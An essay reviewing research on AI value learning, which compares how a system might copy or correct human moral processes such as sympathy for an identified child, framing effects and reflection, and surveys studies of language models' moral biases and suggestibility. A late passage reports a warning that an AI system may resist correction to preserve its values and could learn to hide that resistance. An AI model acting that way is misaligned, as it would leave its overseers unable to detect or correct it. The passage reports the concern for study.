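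Wynn and colleagues collected people's moral ratings of 50 short descriptions of acts, and separately asked people how similar the acts were. They also obtained similarities from 16 models that turn text into lists of numbers and from four versions of GPT. They then gave a simple learning program one set of similarities at a time. Over 1,000 rounds, the program chose among ten acts drawn from half of the list and received a reward based on people's rating of its choice. It then chose among the other half without further learning.

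Programs with more human-like similarities chose better-rated acts and made fewer immoral choices, both while learning and on the unfamiliar acts. This held for most of the ten qualities people rated, including fairness and honesty. Human-like similarities did not significantly help with unfamiliar acts when the quality was difficulty, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. When the researchers rewarded the program for choosing longer descriptions, human-like similarities no longer worked best.

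In the researchers' simulations, human-likeness correlated at 0.65 to 0.75 with the average rating of the chosen acts. This is less impressive than the results with real people, because the simulated similarities came from the moral scores and so contained the answer. When nine chat models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, did the learning task directly, the correlation was only 0.1. Most averaged less than one immoral choice, which left little room for improvement.

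These results support a modest version of the claim about internal variables. Human-like concepts help a system generalise moral ratings, which is encouraging for the translation problem Wentworth raised. But two warehouse workers could agree completely about which acts are similar and still differ in how frightened they are. The program also learned ratings averaged over a group, so it could predict them without representing how any individual arrived at a rating.

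### From knowing to advising

Developers usually train chat models further on human preferences before releasing them to the public. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested how such models answer moral questions. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in their first study they gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good to 285 Americans and four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1.

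In the dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. They also tended to answer "no", which people did not. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether the warehouse worker should report her colleague and when asked whether she should keep quiet. Both biases reappeared in a second study with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and in a third that used everyday conflicts from Reddit. The models were also more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good.

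The bias towards "no" may say little about a model's moral views. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) attributes it to the form of the question and describes such effects with a version of the noisy-choice rule:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

Here θ can be read as the model's underlying leaning, m is how far the form of the question shifts the answer, and s sets how decisive the model is. Suppose a model leans towards reporting by 0.5, and m and s are both 1. It recommends reporting 82% of the time under one form of the question and 38% under the opposite form. Anyone who asked in only one form could draw the wrong conclusion, but averaging the underlying scores from both forms, 1.5 and −0.5, recovers the leaning of 0.5.

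Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They argue that earlier conclusions about language models' moral judgments therefore do not hold up. This objection applies whether or not the earlier results were favourable to the models.

Cheung and colleagues' fourth study is the most directly relevant to preference training. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the original model, the chat version and Centaur. Only the chat version showed strong biases towards inaction and towards "no". 404 Media quotes the paper's warning that the intuitions of ordinary people and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". Similarly, Binz and colleagues tested three other versions of Llama with extra training for purposes such as following instructions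 and reasoning, and none predicted people's choices better than the original.

So training a model to give answers that people like does not reliably make it act on what it knows about them, and may make it less likely to do so. The comparison involves only one family of models, and other companies' training may have different effects. Some difference from human behaviour is also desirable, since a good adviser would not copy the worker's fear, but a preference for inaction regardless of her situation does not help her.

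### Irrelevant stories and social pressure

Some experiments suggest that irrelevant surroundings can affect people's moral behaviour. In one, the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful, and in another the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar effect in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1. They inserted a short, irrelevant story before a moral question. The story was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as one about a picnic or a foul smell. Some tests used pictures instead.

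Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule. In cases with a clear right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, Llama was over 30 percentage points less likely to choose that answer after an unpleasant story than after no story. But compared with a neutral story, the largest drop in any model was a little over 10 points. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from having any irrelevant story in the prompt, which looks more like confusion than a bad mood. Qwen provides better evidence of a mood-like effect. When judging other people's everyday behaviour, it was over 15 points more likely to answer "It's wrong" after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one.

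GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four, was much steadier. The stories had no significant effect on how it judged other people, though unpleasant ones made it somewhat less likely to follow moral rules itself. The 30-point figure thus describes a small model and is a poor guide to how the best current ones behave. A value learner also needs to represent how a foul smell affects the worker's judgment without being affected itself, so a perfect match with people is not the goal.

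Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, studied pressure from other people's opinions. They put factual and moral questions to nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen3, and then added a claim that experts or most people favoured one answer. The claim never came with a reason. Under the strongest wording, the models changed their answers at these average rates:

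| | Wrong answers changed when the claim was right | Right answers changed when the claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral questions | 36.8% | 37.1% |

The models followed good advice somewhat more often than bad on factual questions, but not on moral ones, where more capable models did no better. The models yielded more to both kinds of claim when asked to reason step by step, and less when told to judge independently.

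Kim and Flanigan call this a distinct moral failure, but their figures suggest a simpler explanation. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers agreed with the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, the ones marked "right" don't differ in kind from the ones marked "wrong", so pressure should overturn both equally often. The rates would be nearly equal even if the models had firm moral views of their own.

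The low scores are questionable too. GPT-4o agreed with the benchmark 48.6% of the time, yet it was among the chat models that rarely chose an immoral act in Wynn and colleagues' task, which used acts adapted from the same benchmark. The models in that task could see how people had rated their earlier choices, which would have helped. But Kim and Flanigan may also have removed information the models needed when they turned the benchmark into two-option questions.

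The benchmark can show how often models give way to misleading claims even if some of its own moral answers are wrong. Misleading claims overturned 10% of Llama 3.1 70B's "right" moral answers and 68% of GPT-4o-mini's. Even when models gave their first answer a probability above 90%, misleading claims overturned 41% of moral answers and 19% of factual ones. If the warehouse worker mentions that everyone at work thinks she should let the theft go, some models may agree with her colleagues merely because she mentioned their opinion.

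Similar pressure also affects somewhat newer models. PsyPost describes a game in which players pay to uncover hidden prizes before choosing a basket. Nudges swayed 14 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, more than people. The game had no moral content, so it shows only that models can be more suggestible than the people they are supposed to simulate.

### Processes and methods compared

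The table below compares the standard form of each method. "Represented" means that the method has a separate component for the process. "Assumed away" means that the method ignores the process or treats its effects as value or random error. "Possibly implicit" means that the system may have learned the process from data, but nobody has clearly separated it from other influences.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes away all six processes, even when the reward is split into several values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives each value its own reward and infers how much weight a person puts on it, but still assumes the person chooses by adding up the weighted rewards. The paper mentions the view that quick feelings drive most moral judgments, and accepts some simplification so that a computer can work with the values.

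Reward models may learn rules because they score whole conversations, and a model can be given a written principle to consider what someone knew or intended. Explicit cognitive models, which here include reward models that account for regret or an evaluator's beliefs, together represent every process in the table, but no single model represents them all. Different models cover habits, recall, false beliefs and cut-offs, usually for one narrow task. Language models that simulate people, including those that work from interviews, have the widest coverage, but it is least certain what they represent.

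| Process | Inverse reinforcement learning | Reward models | Written principles | Explicit cognitive models | Language models as simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling and habit | Assumed away | Assumed away | Assumed away | Represented | Possibly implicit |
| Memory | Assumed away | Assumed away | Assumed away | Represented | Possibly implicit |
| Imagination | Assumed away | Assumed away | Assumed away | Represented | Possibly implicit |
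| Beliefs | Assumed away | Assumed away | Possibly implicit | Represented | Possibly implicit |
| Rules | Assumed away | Possibly implicit | Represented | Represented | Possibly implicit |
| Shortcuts | Assumed away | Assumed away | Assumed away | Represented | Possibly implicit |

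## Which processes to copy and which to correct

A system that represented all six processes accurately would also represent the mistakes they cause, and would still have to decide which processes to act on. Suppose a woman sees a photograph of a seven-year-old girl facing starvation, reads her story and gives $50. The next day she gets a letter about a thousand children in the same danger, with no names or pictures, and throws it away. An AI system that manages her donations could learn to favour any child with a photograph. It could instead treat the photograph as a distraction and send her money wherever the need is greatest.

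At least three explanations fit what she did. She may think people owe more to someone whose story they know, in which case her sympathy is part of what she values. She may care about all the children equally but feel nothing when she reads a number, in which case her sympathy misdirects her. Or she may believe that $50 makes no difference to a thousand children. The system can check the third explanation by telling her that $50 would feed one of the thousand for as long as it would feed the girl, and seeing whether she changes her choice. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors, so the system needs another test to choose between the first two.

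### A named child and a statistic

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, studied this pattern with real money. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for filling in a survey, then handed them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old from Mali. The other gave statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. The average gifts were:

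| | Letter about Rokia | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson first | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave Rokia less. Across both letters, the average gift fell from $2.00 to $1.31. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so we can't tell from the inconsistency whether people give too much to one child or too little to millions. A system that corrected the woman's donations only for consistency could do so by cancelling the $50.

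The usual gap is probably much smaller than these figures suggest. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, which found no effect. *Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 3,671 people, in which showing participants a child's name, age and photograph did not make them more generous. The woman's behaviour is therefore a useful test case but a poor description of people in general, and a system would need evidence from her own choices before correcting her for it.

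Language models may show the identifiable victim effect more strongly than people do. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, asked 16 models to allocate a hypothetical $5. On average they favoured the identified victim by 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the figure from a meta-analysis of human studies. The effect reached 1.56 in one model trained to follow instructions, while some reasoning models favoured the statistical victims. Telling models to think step by step increased the average effect from 0.15 to 0.41, and only telling them to reason as utilitarians reliably removed it. A developer who used such a model to simulate donors could copy a bias that is weak in most donors.

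### Reflection and full information

One test is whether the woman would endorse the influence of her sympathy after thinking about it. *On the limits of idealized values* describes the general view behind this test, which is that something is valuable for a person if she would care about it, want it or approve of it after some idealising procedure. The procedure might involve reflection and argument, full information, the removal of biases, or "vivid imaginative acquaintance with the relevant facts".

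The test works well for the smoker, who already wishes he could stop, and for the actor with the stage knife. It is less decisive for the woman. If she saw her two decisions side by side, she might regret throwing the letter away, or she might be glad she had helped somebody she felt she knew. Removing her biases first would not help, because the test is supposed to determine whether her sympathy is a bias.

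The outcome may also depend on how she reflects. In another experiment by Small and colleagues, people who had just done arithmetic gave significantly less to an identified child than people who had just written down their feelings about words such as "baby". Neither task told them anything about the child. Thinking harder does not always make people less generous. Small and colleagues cite a study in which undistracted liberals supported subsidised treatment equally for AIDS patients they blamed for their infection and those they did not. When a second task distracted them, they gave less support to treatment for the patients they blamed. These experiments measured what people did after a prompt to think or feel, and nobody asked participants which state of mind they would trust.

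A related test is what the woman would choose if she knew all the relevant facts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a partial solution. The test can handle preferences that change because people learn something, but not preferences shaped by addiction or an oppressive environment.

It is also unclear what knowing all the facts about a thousand children would involve. Norlin (1995), reviewing the philosopher Connie Rosati's criticism of such tests, explains that the tests require a person to understand her options "both intellectually and imaginatively". The woman already understands intellectually that a thousand is more than one. Picturing each child for one minute would take her almost 17 hours. Her sympathy might not grow with each child, since Raiyan describes research in which people's positive feelings declined as the number of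 children rose from one to two to eight. Someone who could feel for a thousand children at once would have a very different mind from hers, so their choices would be weak evidence of what she values.

### Reflection relies on memory and imagination

When the woman reflects, she uses some of the processes she is trying to judge. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, asked 168 people about hypothetical donations to one or five children. Names and photographs gave participants a more coherent mental image of the children. Those with a more coherent image felt more sympathy, and those with more sympathy offered more money. In a second study with real donations, identifying the children again produced a clearer image, and clearer images went with more sympathy, but identified children did not receive more money.

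If the woman reviews her decisions by imagining their results, she can easily picture the girl eating a meal. She may picture the thousand as a crowd, or as one child who represents them all. She may also remember the decision she is proud of more clearly, because people tend to remember their good deeds in more detail than their wrongs. Even a minute of imagining can change a judgment, as Byrne's before-and-after ratings showed. If she then approves of her sympathy, the photograph may have caused her approval too.

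Some reflection doesn't require such images. K.C., the amnesic patient, still judged moral dilemmas by a principle about the good of the many. The woman could likewise adopt the principle that every child counts equally. But people usually test a principle against particular cases, which she would have to remember or imagine.

Reflection is still useful despite this circularity. People use their eyes to read the ruler that shows them an optical illusion, and they trust the ruler because they agree on what it measures. The woman can likewise check her sympathy with arithmetic, but she may not accept the arithmetic as final. A system could ask her to reflect on different days, sometimes starting with the girl's story and sometimes with the numbers. If she reached the same view each time, that view would probably not be a product of one image or memory. If her answers differed, the system would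 have no good reason to call any one of them her real value.

### Stability across framings

Another test is to count whatever stays the same across different presentations as the value, and whatever changes as distortion. Small and colleagues gave each of 159 people one of three letters. The average gift was $2.38 after a letter about Rokia, a starving child; $1.14 after a letter with statistics; and $1.43 after a letter with both. The average was at least $1.14 in every case, so by this test people value a starving child at roughly what they give when nothing moves them. The test is flawed because a response can stay the same across presentations without reflecting careful thought.

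The test works better when the presentations contain the same information. In a separate experiment, Small and colleagues told some people that we react more strongly to individuals and others that we react less strongly to statistics. Gifts did not differ significantly between the two groups. If such a change in wording had affected the woman's gift, she would probably agree that it shouldn't have. A photograph is different because it may help her understand what hunger is like for a child. A system can therefore use this test to remove the effects of wording and order, but not to decide how much her sympathy should count.

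### Roles and agreement

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should be able to agree on those norms. On this view, a system that distributes food for a relief agency should ignore photographs, because the children's families would be unlikely to agree to a rule that fed the most photogenic child first. A personal assistant that handles the woman's own $50 could let her give it to the girl. Neither system would have to find the woman's true preferences or determine whether her sympathy is a value or an error.

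People may fail to agree on norms, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is less of a problem than it seems. Designers can use norms that people would accept if they negotiated, as in virtual bargaining. If a system barely affects anyone but its user, it can serve that user's aims. People should also find it easier to agree on a few norms than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

The thousand children are a difficult case for this approach. Nobody will ask them what they think of the assistant, so somebody has to imagine their agreement, and people find it hard to imagine a thousand strangers. Resource-rational contractualism has the same weakness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm, and they suggest choosing annotators from the people most directly affected.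 That could work for a chatbot's users, but starving children are unlikely to become annotators. Existing roles are not a safe guide either because, as the paper acknowledges, many social norms are oppressive.

### Debunking explanations

A process might also lose its authority once people learn where it came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that a pill caused the belief. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a reason to hold it. Debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values:

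1. Natural selection strongly shaped a certain value.
2. Natural selection favours what helps organisms reproduce, whether or not it is morally true.
3. So the value is unjustified, although it might be correct by coincidence.

In the woman's case, the argument would be that her distant ancestors met individuals in need but never read statistics about them. Selection could therefore have favoured sympathy for individuals even if people with known stories matter no more than anyone else.

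It is hard to know where to stop. Her concern for the thousand, if she has any, presumably grew out of the same evolved sympathy, so the argument applies to that too. Dale and Saad worry that an AI system trained to reject prejudice because of its tribal origins might also reject the importance of friends and family. They think it is safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, because people can correct an overlooked error later, while a wrong change could make an otherwise safe system dangerous.

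Debunking also has less force when the aim is to learn what a particular person values. Her sympathy doesn't misrepresent her values merely because it evolved. The reflection test already covers whether she still wants to act on it once she knows its origin.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post, takes the opposite approach and uses evolution to define human values. It proposes that evolutionary psychology can supply a "theory of errors" to explain how intuitions go wrong in conditions unlike those in which they evolved. A letter about a thousand distant children seems to present such conditions. But the post treats behaviour as a mistake when it is maladaptive. Giving $50 to a stranger on another continent probably does nothing for the woman's survival or reproduction, so by that standard her gift would be the error and throwing the letter away would be sensible.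 Evolution may explain both reactions, but it is a poor basis for deciding which one she should keep.

### What people profess and what they do

People's stated ideals can differ from their conduct even when nobody is mistaken about the facts. In their first experiment, Small and colleagues also asked participants how upset and sympathetic they felt, how much moral responsibility they had to help, and how appropriate it was to give. None of these ratings differed significantly between the two letters, but participants who had not received the lesson gave more than twice as much to Rokia. A learner trained on the ratings would infer that people feel about equally responsible for one child and for millions, while a learner trained on the gifts would infer a strong preference for the one child.

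People may also avoid finding out what their ideals require. Vu and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. When they could see all the amounts, 73% chose the equal split. In another version, participants saw only their own payment and had to click a button to reveal the stranger's. Many left it hidden and took the larger payment. A meta-analysis of 6,531 people found that generous choices fell by an average of 16 percentage points when people could stay ignorant.

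A value learner using the noisy-choice rule would infer that generosity is worth 1.0 more than selfishness if 73% of people chose generously, but only 0.3 more if 57% did. The full-information test favours the first estimate, since people chose generously once they knew the consequences. But Vu and colleagues distinguish giving out of concern from "giving in", which means giving to avoid guilt or to keep a good opinion of oneself. In their experiments, participants who chose to reveal the consequences gave more than participants who saw them automatically. Those who chose to look probably already cared more, so some of the people who gave only when shown the facts may have been giving in.

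Copying conduct could make matters worse. A shopping assistant trained on what the woman clicks might learn to hide how factories treat their workers, because she buys more when she doesn't know. Copying her professed ideals is also risky, since she may profess them partly to impress others. Reminding her of them may not help. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports on a VU Amsterdam working paper that concludes that people with stronger prosocial values give more, but that reminders of those values do not increase giving.

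Current language models seem to lean towards the professed side. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 18 models with social survey data and found that post-training, the stage in which developers make a model helpful and safe, shifted answers towards benevolence. Surveys mostly record what people say about themselves, so a model with this bias may describe people as kinder than they claim to be. If the woman's assistant used such a model to guess what it didn't know about her, it could overestimate how much she wants to give to the thousand.

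The assistant would do better to estimate separately what a user professes and what she does, and to ask her in advance which should guide a particular kind of decision. For example, it could ask at a calm moment whether she wants to see how her purchases affect other people, or whether to set aside 2% of her salary for children she will never hear about. If she agrees and leaves the arrangement in place, the assistant has some reason to favor her stated ideal over her later impulses. If she always finds a reason to postpone it, she may admire the ideal more than she wants to live by it.

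### Asking instead of modelling

All this psychology might be unnecessary if a system could ask people what they want, leave important decisions to them and accept correction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal assistant does much of this. It does not assume what a person prefers, and when a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without declaring one best. Dale and Saad similarly suggest training a system to seek a human overseer's approval before any high-stakes action. They doubt that imitation, inverse reinforcement learning or human feedback can teach it to respond well to debunking arguments, partly because experts disagree about what a good response would be.

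The approach is attractive for the woman's assistant because a wrong theory of her sympathy could misdirect years of donations, while she can answer a question in a minute.

But her answers come from the same processes as her donations. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports several experiments in which first asking people how much they would give to one child changed how much they would give to a group. Pictures and stories mostly affected emotions without making people more willing to give. An assistant that first asked her about one child could therefore receive different instructions from one that first asked about the thousand, and following those instructions perfectly would not remove the difference.

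Her corrections have a similar weakness, because she can only correct what she notices. If the assistant stopped supporting the girl, the girl's letters would stop and the woman might complain, but nothing would alert her if it neglected the thousand. She might also prefer not to know. An approval screen with a "see who this affects" button would closely resemble the experiment with the hidden payment, and many people would probably approve without pressing the button.

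Waiting for approval also favours leaving things as they are. Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which would act only when most or all of its members agreed. If a utilitarian member voted to move the woman's $50 to the children in greatest need and a defender of common-sense morality voted against, her donations would stay as they were. Dale and Saad accept that a bias towards inaction is wrong for some situations, such as driving on a highway. A famine may be another. They also warn that a system may resist correction, since many sets of values give it a reason to preserve them, and that punishing visible resistance could teach it to resist in ways nobody detects.

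These problems are a reason to combine asking the woman with some psychology, though not necessarily a full model of her mind. To question her well, the assistant needs to know that order, pictures and convenient ignorance can affect her answers, but it doesn't need to work out how much sympathy contributed to each of her past gifts. It could describe one of the thousand children as fully as the girl, change which comes first, and tell her what each choice leaves undone. If she still wanted to help the girl whose story she read first, the assistant would have a good reason to respect her choice about her own money. If her answer changed with the order, it should tell her so and let her decide again.
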